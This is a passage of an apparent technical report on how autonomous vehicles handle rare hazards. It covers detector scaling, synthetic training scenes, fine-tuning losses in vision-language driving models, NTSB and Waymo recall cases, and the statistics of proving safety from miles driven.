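On a test with strollers, animals, traffic cones and other difficult classes, mAP rose 5.5 percent from the 25-million to the 96-million model and a further 7.9 percent from the 96-million to the 483-million model. On a tougher benchmark of rare and hard cases, the largest model's error rate was 25 percent lower, in relative terms, than the 96-million model's.

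Outsiders can't check either result. The first relies on Waymo's internal data, and Li and colleagues report the second in one sentence, without naming the benchmark, listing the underlying scores or saying what they held fixed. For their main scaling curves, they kept the training data the same and changed the size of one part of the network, so larger models also used more computation. They probably did the same for the rare-case comparison.

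On the public Waymo Open Dataset, which covers only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, accuracy rose from 71.5 percent for the 96-million-parameter model to 78.3 percent for the largest, with the same training stages for both. The shortfall from a perfect score fell from 28.5 to 21.7 points, or by 24 percent, close to the 25 percent on the other benchmark. The two benchmarks use different metrics, but the similar reductions suggest that a larger model improves accuracy on rare and common objects at about the same rate.

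More data of the same kind also had diminishing returns. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to mistakes in the automatic labels and partly to redundancy in driving data, even between separate segments. Automatic labelling can also leave out rare objects. The team trained only on labels with a confidence of at least 0.3, so an object that the labelling model doesn't recognise adds no training example.

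### Synthetic scenes

When a fleet has recorded almost no examples of an object, developers can generate synthetic ones. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did this for trucks that carry large trees. The team had found fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. From behind, branches hide almost the whole truck, so it doesn't look like an ordinary vehicle.

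M4World generates matching camera video and lidar scans from a scene description that gives each object's position and class, and shows its appearance in words and a picture. Cheng and colleagues adapted the generator to the trucks by training a small add-on for a few hundred steps, half on the rare clips and half on ordinary driving. They then generated 500 ten-second clips and trained a detector on them and 50,000 real ones.

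| Training data | Recall on tree-hauling trucks | mAP on the regular test |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| The same, plus 500 synthetic clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

The test has 99 labelled boxes of the trucks, so the detector went from finding one to finding 69. Adding 1 percent to the training data produced this large increase, so the lack of examples almost certainly caused the failure. It is less certain how well the detector would do on other tree-hauling trucks. At ten frames per second, 99 boxes could show a single truck for ten seconds. Cheng and colleagues also don't say whether the trucks in the test differ from those used to adapt the generator. If they were the same, the detector may have learned to recognise particular trucks. The study also doesn't include a comparison with a detector that saw the few real clips many times, which would show how much the synthetic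 clips added.

The reported benefit was also limited to this object. The regular score barely changed, and the team gives no detection results for other rare objects, such as a truck carrying scaffolding. The generator could also produce a cement mixer from an edited photograph, but the team didn't test whether this improved detection. The method suits failures that developers already know about, and a fleet operator could use it to fix one after an incident.

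*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses real recordings of rare events and generates only the missing camera views. Many such events exist only as dashcam video from a single front camera, but driving models often need several views. OpenLongTail estimates how the car moved and generates matching side and rear views. The team used the resulting video to train Alpamayo R1, a model that plans a path from camera images. They then tested it in a closed-loop simulator, where the model's steering and braking determined which images it received next. Higher driving scores in the table are better.

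| Extra training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random drives and rare events, all views real | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random drives and rare events, side views generated | 0.748 | 0% |
| The same, plus Waymo events with generated views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the random drives, which cut the collision rate by 47.7 points, compared with 11.1 points for the rare events. The original model may have failed largely because it wasn't adapted to this setting rather than because it lacked rare examples.

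The remaining differences amount to one or two collisions. Liu and colleagues write that they tested 53 events, but the percentages fit a total of about 18, which would make 11.1 percent two events and 5.6 percent one. If two collisions were split at random between two groups of 18 events, both would land in the same group about half the time. The results therefore can't show that the rare events prevented collisions, but they do suggest that generated side views are nearly as useful as real ones.

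Adding the Waymo events raised the driving score for uncommon vehicles from 0.717 to 0.765, but lowered it for complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699 and brought back one collision there. Liu and colleagues blame the decline on a mismatch in content. Their original data had 62 cases of a police officer or worker directing traffic, and the Waymo data had none. Waymo clips with real side views led to the same collision rate, so the generator wasn't the problem. Extra examples labeled "complex intersection" evidently don't help much if they show a different kind of intersection, although differences this small may also be due to chance.

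### What fine-tuning can erase

Vision-language models have learned about strollers, deer and fallen trees from general images and text, even if no driving dataset shows them. Developers then fine-tune these models on driving data, which consist mostly of common situations, and this can undo some of the advantage.

*CoLT-Drive* tests how models respond to 50 types of obstacle inserted at different positions in 29 real driving scenes. The road, the car's motion and the route stay the same within a scene, so a change in the correct response must come from the obstacle. The model receives an image and chooses one action for speed and one for steering, such as "slow down" and "nudge left". Three people decided which pairs of actions were acceptable for each image. The test has 3,536 images, half of them with the other moving vehicles removed.

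The team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model small enough to run in a car, on about 200,000 driving samples, none of which came from the test. The table shows the percentage of acceptable answers. The last column shows results from a check on 75 real photographs of rare situations.

| Version of the model | Ordinary driving | Inserted rare objects | Real rare situations |
|---|---|---|---|
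| Pretrained | 12.4 | 50.3 | 49.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.3 | 32.4 | 30.7 |
| Merged with the pretrained model | 55.9 | 53.0 | 52.0 |
| The team's full method | 52.8 | 60.8 | 61.3 |

Fine-tuning made the model much better at ordinary driving but much worse with rare objects. Skipping fine-tuning isn't a solution either, because on ordinary driving the pretrained model scored only half the 24.7 percent that a program would get by always answering "slow down, keep lane."

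Merging the two models, by setting each weight between its pretrained and fine-tuned values, avoids most of this trade-off. The merged model kept almost all of the gain in ordinary driving and scored slightly higher on rare objects than the pretrained model. For the full method, the team froze the merged model and trained several small add-ons, plus a router that sets how much each one contributes. Training used the same driving data as ordinary fine-tuning, so the higher score on rare objects didn't come from more rare examples.

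The test scores actions, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the object. In the images with traffic, fine-tuning lowered the score on road hazards from 35.6 to 10.9 percent. The score on harmless objects, for which a car should usually continue, fell only from 91.0 to 88.3 percent. A model that had learned to keep driving by default would produce this pattern even if it recognised every object.

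Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) test recognition more directly in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*. They built a benchmark, Fidelity Driving Bench, from 15 driving datasets. To find unusual scenes, they gave each kind of element, such as "police officer" or "geese", a rarity of log((N + α)/(n + α)), where N is the number of images, n is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They added up the rarities in each image, corrected for images with long lists of common objects, and had people choose 1,000 scenes from the highest-scoring ones. The model being tested lists the noteworthy objects in a scene, and a second language model awards one point for each object clearly mentioned and half a point for a vague mention.

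Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 36.8 percent on these objects before fine-tuning. It scored 23.6 percent after Mao and colleagues trained all its weights on driving data, and 23.8 percent when they instead used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Five other models lost between 29 and 57 percent of their original scores with LoRA. Mao and colleagues reduced the loss by leaving the original weights unchanged and adding learned prompts and specialised modules, which gave a score of 29.0 percent. On traffic questions, this method scored 41.0 percent, compared with 28.7 percent for the pretrained model.

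This result is more surprising because the training data covered 180,000 scenes, including some from collections made specifically for rare events. A more varied driving dataset therefore doesn't by itself prevent the loss. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning taught the models to give shorter answers, which would lower the score because it counts what a model mentions. A model that still recognised the geese but no longer listed them would lose the same points as one that had forgotten what geese look like.

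### Which failures more examples repair

Adding examples works best when developers know which object causes errors, they can obtain varied examples of it, and the sensors record enough to distinguish it. Long trailers and tree-hauling trucks meet these conditions. Strollers meet them only if developers find new examples, because duplicating existing ones doesn't help.

Adding rare examples, larger models or synthetic scenes can't repair a failure caused by missing information. If a distant person could be either a child or an adult, a better-trained detector still can't determine which, so the planner has to account for the uncertainty. A planner that uses only the most likely label will treat the person as an adult whenever that is more likely. A more cautious planner also weighs the harm from each mistake. If p is the probability of a child, H the expected harm from failing to slow down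 for a child, and D the harm from slowing down unnecessarily for an adult, the car should slow down when pH > (1 − p)D, or p > D/(D + H). If H is 99 times D, the threshold is 1 percent. A detector output of 10 percent for "child" would then be enough for the car to slow down, even though that label would be wrong nine times out of ten.

Nobody can collect or generate examples of unanticipated objects in advance, but general knowledge helps models handle them. GPT-5.5, a much larger model from OpenAI with no special driving training, scored only 40.0 percent on ordinary driving but chose acceptable actions for 83.0 percent of the images in *CoLT-Drive*. Larger models don't always do better on these images. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 59.0 percent, less than the 8-billion version's 65.5 percent.

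A car can also slow down for anything solid in its path. The full method in *CoLT-Drive* moved in this direction, answering "slow down" for 84.7 percent of the rare-object images. Compared with the pretrained model, its score in images with traffic rose from 36.2 to 82.5 percent on people and animals and from 38.3 to 69.7 percent on blocked roads. But it fell from 30.0 to 22.2 percent on lifeless obstacles and from 91.0 to 83.7 percent on harmless objects, mainly because the model wrongly steered around things it could have passed.

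## Road failures reported by investigators, regulators and companies

An experiment can test a detector or a planning model separately, but a car on the road has to detect an object, classify it, predict where it will go and decide how to respond. A failure can start at any of these steps. In most of the well-documented cases, the car had detected the relevant object and the failure occurred at a later step.

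Two US federal agencies publish much of the evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious accidents and recommends changes, but it can't order them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, and a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall report with it. Companies usually fix recalled robotaxis, or driverless taxis, by sending new software to the cars, often before filing the report.

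### Uber's test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was outside a crosswalk, about 400 feet from the nearest intersection. The car was a modified Volvo SUV with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry, and the street lights were on.

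The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph and was about 110 metres away. The timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* shows that the software continued to detect her but repeatedly changed its classification of her.

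| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
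| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The label affected how the software predicted motion. The software normally worked out an object's speed and direction from its earlier positions, but whenever the label changed, it stopped using the positions recorded under the old label. With no history, it treated the woman as stationary. If the label then stayed the same for a moment, the software combined the short new history with a "goal", the typical behaviour of that class. Vehicles and bicycles usually follow their lane, so when the software labelled her as either, it predicted that she would travel along the road.

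She was in fact walking across it. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves almost 3 metres sideways in two seconds, which should be enough for a tracker to detect if it keeps past positions. The software could have predicted the collision without identifying what she was.

Uber's software never labelled the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that Uber's design didn't consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and the software assigned the goal of crossing only to pedestrians near one. Even without that goal, a steady "pedestrian" label would have helped, because the software could then have predicted her path from her measured speed.

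The system also responded late. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds it calculated that this was no longer possible. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at such moments so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. After the pause, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the system wasn't designed to brake hard just to reduce the speed of impact. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit her. According to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the NTSB's first findings, Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to reduce erratic driving, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named this as the probable cause of the crash and also criticised Uber's safety management.

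A car travelling at 44 mph needs roughly 30 to 40 metres to stop under hard braking. When the label first changed to "bicycle", the car was still about 50 metres away, so a correct prediction at that point could have saved her life.

People, bicycles and crossings between intersections are all common on city streets. A person pushing a bicycle is less common, and more training examples might have made the software's label for the woman steadier. But scarce examples don't explain why the software discarded her path or why it didn't predict that she would cross there. A benchmark could easily have missed the problem, since CODA's main score would have counted a well-fitting box around her as a hit whatever its label.

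Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second pause and left the Volvo's own emergency braking switched on. When Uber replayed the sensor recordings through the new software, the software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The replay tested only the case the engineers knew best. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2021 without having run a driverless service.

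### A pickup towed at an angle

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reported a much rarer situation in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards while driving straight ahead in a turn lane. The pickup's wheels were turned, so it stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup.

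The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

Waymo attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion. It doesn't say what motion the software predicted, or whether the software first misestimated the pickup's heading. Pickups and tow trucks are ordinary vehicles, so this was a case of contextual rarity. Waymo calls the arrangement "exceptionally rare" but doesn't say how often its cars encounter it.

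The second collision shows how failures in a fleet can be linked. Waymo's cars ran the same software, so a strange load that one car misjudged was likely to cause the same error in the next, whereas a second human driver may well judge it correctly. The two collisions are therefore better evidence of one unfamiliar hazard than of two independent mistakes.

Waymo began installing a correction on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January. It filed the recall, which covered 444 vehicles, in February. Waymo did not mention another collision of this kind in its later recall reports on school buses and construction zones. But if the arrangement is as rare as Waymo believes, the lack of a repeat is weak evidence that the correction works.

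### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. School buses are common on weekdays in term time. In autumn 2025, video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

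Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the cars' failure to stay stopped for school buses to a conflict between the rule to stop for them and the rule to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

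These cars had detected the bus and had usually begun to respond correctly. The fault was in prediction and the decision based on it, so more pictures of school buses would probably not have prevented it. Waymo also states that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, so miles driven with earlier software couldn't have revealed it.

The first known incident was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such incidents, and the company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritises staying stopped for the bus over clearing the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

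The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses when Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would stop driving while children travel to and from school. Waymo declined to suspend service in school districts because it considered its software fixes sufficient, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January the Austin count had reached 23, and a district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the software update.

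One of the later cases had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's mistake. According to the NTSB, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026, and its software queried a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed. Perception also played a part, because the software evidently couldn't determine the state of the signals by itself, even though a school bus is a familiar object.

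On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to assess whether the 2025 correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a summary of the agency's filing, omits the total number of incidents because NHTSA treats it as confidential. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March.

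Most of the violations could have come after the correction even if it helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction, and about nine months of school have passed since. For example, if there were ten violations a month before the correction and two and a half a month afterwards, the monthly rate would have fallen by three quarters, but there would still be 20 violations before and about 22 after. The later violations prove that the correction didn't solve the whole problem, but nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can calculate how much it helped.

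### Freeway construction zones

Closed lanes led to two Waymo recalls in 2026, even though lane closures are routine on American freeways and traffic cones are among the objects that detectors handle best.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists the events behind the recall. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction zone.

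Waymo says its cars in Phoenix didn't recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, it says, the software may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car began to behave strangely near a merge of several lanes. His account would fit a car that entered the closed lane to avoid other traffic.

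An invented example shows how this can happen even when the detector has boxed every cone. Suppose a planner adds up penalties for each possible path, with 10 points for squeezing between two merging cars and 6 for crossing a line of cones. It will choose the closed lane. More training images of cones wouldn't change this choice, but a higher penalty for crossing the cones would. If the software instead didn't understand that the cones formed a closure, more examples of different closures could help.

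Waymo's software update improves the recognition of construction zones, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. The company also tried to keep cars away from planned closures and let remote workers do more to help. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all with Waymo's fifth-generation system.

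In July 2026, Zoox, the robotaxi company owned by Amazon, issued a recall after one of its cars entered a smoke-covered fire scene. Few cars encounter such a scene. Either the software didn't identify the smoke as something to avoid, or it did and the car still drove on. Dense smoke also hides objects from cameras and scatters lidar light, so a detector may have too little information to find a firefighter, even if it was trained on many examples. The safest response is to stop before the smoke, which a car can do without knowing what the smoke hides.

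### California's restriction and the November recalls

Waymo's correction for construction zones did not prevent further incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents listing eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Shortly afterwards, a Waymo tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on a California freeway, and it briefly drove on the shoulder.

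The police were carrying out a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while workers clear debris ahead. No sign tells drivers what to do, and Hogan recalls being confused at first but staying behind the police car. The police car in front of the Waymo was a familiar object, but its movements had an unusual meaning.

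On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* lists the grounds as three entries into construction zones near Burlingame and an attempt to pass a patrol car.

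Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide a week later and filed two more recalls with NHTSA on 19 November. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company attributed the closed-lane entries to unusual circumstances and said they had caused no reported collisions or injuries. It also said that its rate of injury crashes is lower than that of human drivers.

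The company and the regulator were partly addressing different questions. A low crash rate over all roads doesn't show that driving through construction zones at speed is safe, since those zones account for a tiny share of the miles driven. The lack of collisions isn't very reassuring either, because the recall reports describe at least 24 entries into these zones in 2026, and whether another entry injures anyone depends on where the workers are standing.

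Press reports differ on how many vehicles the November recalls cover. Rivers gives 4,488 for each recall, as does Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, citing the NHTSA filing. The Machine Record mentions a report of 3,871. That figure appears in Waymo's filing for the earlier construction-zone recall and was probably copied from there. The correct figure, 4,488, is higher because the earlier recall covered only fifth-generation vehicles, while the November recalls also include the sixth generation.

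When Waymo filed the recall, it was still working on a permanent fix to stop its cars from entering closed lanes. In the meantime, it keeps the cars off freeways. This shrinks the operational design domain and prevents further entries, but it does not improve how the software handles a closure.

The other November recall concerns intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. In the collision that led to it, a Waymo was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the car probably set off once it could no longer see the officer. It had evidently recognised the officer, although police officers are among the classes that detectors in the nuScenes comparison handle worst, but it needed to retain the last instruction. Waymo finished installing a correction on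 6 November, too recently for anyone to know whether it works.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar roles

The table compares the cases that have enough detail to identify the step at fault.

| What the car met | How common it is | Where the fault lay | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person pushing a bicycle between intersections | Fairly common in cities | Classification, prediction and decision | No driverless service to test it |
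| A pickup towed at an angle | Very rare | Prediction | No repeat in the later filings discussed here |
| A stopped school bus | Common | Prediction and decision, and in one case a remote worker | Further violations |
| A closed freeway lane | Common, in many layouts | Recognising the closure, decision, or both | At least 11 further entries |
| An officer hidden from view | Uncommon | Probably decision | Too early to tell |

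These failures involved bicycles, pickups, buses, cones and police officers, and developers can collect many examples of each. None happened because a strange object was missing from a car's class list. Contextual rarity explains the towed pickup well and the closed lanes in part. The school-bus failure can be explained without rarity, since a Waymo software change made its cars worse at handling something common.

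Waymo's flood recall involved a similar failure. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads the company's cars may slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they may be unable to cross, so the fault is in the driving decision rather than in detection.

CODA's bounding boxes can't test for failures like these. *nuReasoning* and WOD-E2E come closer because they score a system's plans, but they can't score what happens after a car leaves the recorded path.

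Hogan expects companies to solve social situations in traffic one at a time, as their cars meet them. The towed pickup may be an example, because the arrangement was specific enough for Waymo to describe exactly. Closed lanes and school buses have been harder. Each closure has a different layout of cones, signs, vehicles and workers, so a correction based on earlier closures may not cover the next one. The school-bus incidents had at least two different causes, and removing one left at least one other.

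### What the reports leave out

Recall reports list failures but not successful encounters, so readers can't calculate failure rates from them. Eleven entries into closed lanes in 40 days would be a failure rate of 1% if the fleet had encountered 1,100 closures, but 0.01% if it had encountered 110,000. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the report doesn't include those figures.

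Near misses are even less visible. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them, which is one reason the district could count violations so precisely. If a car runs over a plank or passes a stroller it never detected, there is no such camera, and there may be no witness or damage. Waymo found the first school-bus event by monitoring its cars, but a company can only find the failures that its monitoring can detect.

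NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank or marked it "not reported" in its reports on the towed pickup, the school buses and the construction zones, and explained the failures elsewhere in general terms. None of the three reports states how many examples of the situation the software had trained on, so they can't show whether scarce data contributed to the failures.

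For the same reason, the absence of unseen objects from this list doesn't show that they are harmless. Common situations produce more reports because cars encounter them more often. Suppose a fleet passes 10,000 closed lanes and wrongly enters ten, and also encounters four fallen power lines and fails to stop for two. There would be ten reports about closed lanes and only two about power lines, although the cars were 500 times as likely to fail when they encountered a power line.

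Successes don't appear in public records either. A robotaxi that stops for a mattress or waits for a loose horse doesn't cause a recall, and the company has no duty to report it. Data on those encounters, and on the ones in which the car drove on, would have to come from the fleet's own driving records.

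## What a number of miles can prove about events not yet seen

A fleet's crash record puts an upper bound on how dangerous the fleet can be, including the danger from hazards it has never encountered. The bound is loose unless the fleet has driven very far, and it holds only while the software and driving conditions stay the same. Even a long record is a poor guide to which hazards remain.

### The 3/n rule

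Suppose a car has the same small probability λ of a fatal crash in every mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−λn). If λ is one in 100 million, a fleet of these cars has an e^(−1), or 37 percent, chance of driving 100 million miles without a fatal crash.

The upper limit on the rate is the λ at which the chance of seeing no events in n miles is 5 percent. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = 3.0, so the limit is 3/n. A fleet with no fatal crashes in 300 million miles therefore has a fatal-crash rate of at most one per 100 million miles, with 95 percent confidence.

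Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this kind of 95 percent confidence describes the test. If the true rate were above the limit, the chance of such a clean record would be at most 5 percent. This does not mean that there is a 95 percent probability that the fleet is safe.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, compares this limit with the record of human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and the limit falls to that rate after about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the limit would rise from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the fleet would need to drive 435 million miles.

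It takes far more driving to show that a fleet is better than human drivers by a given amount. Suppose its true death rate is 20 percent lower. In 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. A count of 43 varies by about 7 in either direction by chance, so the difference is barely statistically significant, and a fleet this good would still fail the significance test half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80 percent chance of passing requires 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the improvement is only 5 percent.

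| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To match the human rate, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20 percent improvement, with an 80 percent chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as exactly known, which makes these figures too low. The US death rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles, and many injuries and minor crashes go unreported.

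They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. Large fleets have since shortened the time needed to cover these distances. Waymo's November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, which would travel 275 million miles in about ten months if each drove eight hours a day at 25 mph. Reaching 11 billion miles would still take them about 35 years. These cars also carry passengers while the evidence accumulates. A message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, compares the problem to certifying aircraft. Regulators can see afterwards that most airliners have had few accidents, but it is difficult to know beforehand whether a new type will do as well.

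### What has to stay the same

The 3/n rule assumes a constant rate, unchanged software and future miles that resemble past ones. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, also assume that testing covers the operational design domain evenly, and warn that favouring some conditions can lead to wrong conclusions. A hypothetical car might cause one death per billion miles in quiet suburbs and one per 10 million in a crowded city centre. It would have a 76 percent chance of driving 275 million suburban miles without a death, but would cause about 27 deaths over the same distance in the city.

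Fleets move to new roads. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo served the public in ten US cities in early 2026 and planned to open in London, where people drive on the left.

Software changes even more often. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that testing has to start again after a change to a single line of planning code, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) takes the same view. This seems too strict for a small update, but updates can introduce dangerous failures, as Waymo's August 2025 release did when it made cars drive past stopped school buses.

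Miles are not fully independent either, as two Waymo collisions with the same towed pickup showed. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for this dependence and finds that more additional testing is needed after failures in direct succession than after the same number of scattered failures.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove in a lemma that a short test can miss a dangerous system even if all the assumptions hold. Suppose one system has an accident with probability p in each hour, another never has accidents, and a tester runs each for 1/p hours. The first system has no accidents during the test with probability (1 − p)^(1/p). Because 1 − p is at least e^(−2p) for p below 0.1, this probability is at least e^(−2), or 13.5 percent. For very small p it is close to 37 percent. If the first system has no accidents, the two records are identical, so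 any fixed procedure that judges systems by their records gives the same result for both.

The lemma covers tests of length 1/p. In a test three times as long, the imperfect system has a 5 percent chance of a clean record, and in one ten times as long it has a 0.005 percent chance. Testers can therefore expose any given imperfect system if they test for long enough, but a system with a low enough accident rate will probably have a clean record after a test of any given length.

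Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that 30 million miles are needed to show that a car matches human drivers. This is a ninth of Kalra and Paddock's figure because they assume a human death rate about three times as high and use 1/p instead of 3/p. For a car a thousand times safer than a human driver, their estimate is 30 billion miles.

### Two fleets with the same number of hazards

How many types of hazard a fleet has yet to meet is a separate question from how far it will drive before the next death. Two fleets could each meet a rare hazard every 10,000 miles on average but face different numbers of hazard types. The first might face 10,000 types, each occurring once per 100 million miles, and the second a million types, each occurring once per 10 billion miles.

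The probability that a hazard type with rate λ per mile is still unseen after n miles is e^(−λn), the same formula as for crashes. The unseen rate is the combined frequency, per mile, of all the hazard types a fleet has not yet encountered. It equals the number of unseen types multiplied by the rate of each.

| Hazard types | Miles driven | Types still unseen | Share unseen | Unseen rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
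| 10,000 | 100 million | 3,700 | 37% | One per 27,000 miles |
| 10,000 | 1 billion | Probably none | Under 0.01% | One per 220 million miles |
| 1 million | 100 million | 990,000 | 99% | One per 10,100 miles |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 905,000 | 90% | One per 11,000 miles |

After a billion miles, each fleet has had about 100,000 encounters with rare hazards. The first has probably met every type, and is very unlikely to have missed more than two. The second still meets a new type every 11,000 miles, almost as often as when it began. The number of repeat encounters distinguishes the two fleets, since their mileage and total encounters are about the same.

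*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that not every rare case is difficult, even if it never came up during development. A car that has never encountered a sofa on the road may still stop for one because it is solid. The crash rate from unseen hazards is the unseen rate multiplied by the probability that the car handles an unfamiliar hazard badly enough to crash.

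### Estimating the unseen rate from hazards met once

No fleet operator knows how many hazard types exist. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, doesn't require this number. It is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of miles driven.

In the example, the first fleet should have met about 3,700 types exactly once after 100 million miles, which gives an estimated unseen rate of one per 27,000 miles. The second should have met about 90,500 types exactly once after a billion miles, which gives one per 11,000 miles, and both estimates match the table.

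A type with rate λ per mile turns up exactly once in n miles with probability λn × e^(−λn). Dividing by n leaves λ × e^(−λn), which is the type's rate multiplied by the probability that it is still unseen. Summing over all types shows that the expected number of types seen exactly once, divided by n, equals the expected total rate of the unseen types. This holds even if some types are much more common than others.

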